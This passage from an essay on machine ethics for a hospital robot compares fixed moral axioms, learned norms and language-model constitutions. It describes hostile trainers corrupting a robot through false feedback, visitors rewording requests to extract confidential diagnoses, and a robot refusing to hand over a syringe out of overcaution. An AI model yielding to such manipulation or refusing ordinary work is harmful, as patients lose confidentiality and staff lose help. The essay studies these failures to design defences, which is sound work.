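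Absolute axioms may also conflict. Olson and Forbus give the example of a surgeon who must cut a patient to cure her. Under their rules, this makes causing harm both obligatory and forbidden. They consider the contradiction useful because it identifies a moral dilemma, which the program might resolve by comparing degrees of harm. Until the program can do that, a robot with these axioms might refuse to hand a nurse a syringe because injections hurt.

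### Who chooses the axioms

Fixed norms protect a robot from its trainers, but they give great power to whoever writes them. Olson (2022) addresses this objection in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, which uses Tay as its main example of why a learning system needs moral axioms. He concedes that a critic could call the axioms just another kind of testimony, given higher status because it comes from the designers. He replies that axioms should be extremely abstract, so that they depend less on any one society's outlook.

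Abstract wording makes agreement easier, but someone still has to decide what the words cover. Nearly everyone opposes harm, but people may disagree about whether talking back to a teacher is harmful. Olson and Forbus discuss a Hindu community that believes eating chicken after a funeral harms a soul in the afterlife. They want their program to treat the norm against it as a convention at most. A designer who shared the community's beliefs would enter different facts about harm and get a different verdict from the same axiom. The dispute then moves from the list of axioms, which anyone can read, to a large knowledge base that few people will examine.

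A hospital can reduce this problem by fixing only a few norms and publishing them with examples of what they cover. Patients and staff should help choose both the norms and the examples. The robot's manufacturer could add prohibitions that apply everywhere, such as one against striking people, but it has no special knowledge of what a ward owes to a dying patient's family. The ethics committee could hear appeals and change a norm after public notice. Trainers could then still challenge a bad norm, but they couldn't change it by repeatedly giving the robot the same feedback.

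Designers also need a technical way to change fixed norms when the committee decides to. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a method that gets a reinforcement learner to follow norms by penalising violations. In the earlier version, developers had to tune the penalties by trial and error and retrain the system whenever a norm changed. They also had no guarantee that the best policy would minimise violations. The new version addresses these limitations by treating each norm as a separate objective.

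### Can good teachers make up for bad ones?

In their 2019 paper on norm competence, Malle and colleagues place more trust in the community. They mention Tay and accept that some people will try to corrupt a robot, but argue that children face bad teachers too. They say human communities must make up for bad teachers and find ways to correct a robot that goes wrong. Their hybrid design includes norms from the start, but the robot can update them.

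The arithmetic partly supports this view. After twenty false "no" answers have reduced the interval for the chart norm to [0.11, 0.12], six honest "yes" answers bring it back above 0.5. If hostile trainers keep supplying three answers in ten, the interval settles around 0.7. Honest trainers can therefore undo much of the damage, provided they are in the majority and keep answering.

But trainers often stop answering. People rarely praise a robot for leaving a chart closed, so the honest yeses might come only after it had read one aloud. Olson points out another weakness in the comparison with children. Exposing a person to millions of false moral lessons could take years or even lifetimes, but doing this to a machine is quite easy. In a community like the Inverted World, where everyone teaches the same wrong norm, there are no good teachers to make up for the bad.

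Still, the two views are compatible for most of what a robot has to learn. Trainers can be allowed to change how it knocks and when it speaks, because a mistake there does little damage and the community is the best authority on its own conventions. Axioms are better for the few prohibitions whose violation would seriously hurt someone. The hard cases are norms in between, such as how much to tell a worried relative, where local knowledge matters but mistakes can do harm.

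### Written rules and the spirit of a norm

Google DeepMind's 2025 work on robot constitutions uses more detailed rules, written in ordinary language. A language model takes the rules and a description of the situation as input and rejects actions that would break the rules. The researchers generated rules from sources such as images of real scenes and hospital injury reports, and developed an automatic way to amend them to allow for exceptions. People can read such a constitution without knowing formal logic, and it can cover specific hazards that five axioms would miss.

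A constitution resists false feedback the way axioms do, as long as trainers cannot edit it. But a language model has to interpret it, and models sometimes change their moral verdicts when someone rewords a case. A visitor who can't change the rule against revealing diagnoses might still reword the request so that the model accepts it. With formal axioms, the same facts always lead to the same verdict, although the program can't apply them to a situation it has no concepts for. A robot with a constitution can quote a rule to justify an action, but this doesn't prove that the rule determined the action.

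A robot that follows a rule exactly may still defeat its purpose. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), Arnold and Scheutz give the example of a plate of cookies with a sign that reads "Take One". Someone could invite colleagues to take one each and then carry off the plate with the remaining cookies, without technically taking more than one. They define the spirit of a norm as the often unstated criteria for following it when circumstances change. They also describe a real delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped on a dropped kerb while a person in a wheelchair was trying to get off the road. Waiting at a crossing is normally correct, but the robot was blocking the person's only way off the road.

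Arnold and Scheutz doubt that a robot can learn the spirit of a norm from approval and disapproval alone, because feedback doesn't reveal the reason behind it. If nurses scold the robot for discussing Ms. Jones' allergies in the corridor, it may learn never to mention them. But in an emergency, it should tell the doctor about them at once, even if a visitor can hear. People could compare more examples for the robot, but Arnold and Scheutz ask whether 100 or 1,000 would be enough to teach it a request such as "show her some respect". They propose combining learned patterns with explicit reasons that people can question and correct. They support their argument with scenarios rather than an experiment, and language models have improved greatly since 2023, so new tests are needed to find out what robots can learn from feedback.

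A robot that is more willing to make exceptions is easier to exploit. Arnold and Scheutz cite a 1957 study by Gresham Sykes and David Matza on how people justify breaking rules, for example by claiming that nobody will get hurt or that a higher loyalty requires it. A visitor could try both on the nurse assistant by saying that Ms. Jones won't mind and that family should look after family. Some critics conclude that designers should not give robots explicit moral reasoning, because bad actors can exploit it. Arnold and Scheutz reply that people can misuse a robot that has no norms just as easily, and that others can at least criticise explicit judgements.

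They recommend that a robot make clear how far it can reason about norms. For example, the nurse assistant could recognise a small set of exceptions that it can verify, such as an emergency call from a doctor. If a visitor offers any other reason to reveal a diagnosis, the robot should keep it confidential, say that it can't judge the request and offer to fetch a nurse. It should also pass the visitor's reason to the people who review its norms. If the same reason keeps coming up and the ethics committee finds it convincing, the committee can add an exception for every ward, without the robot having to judge whether a particular visitor is honest.
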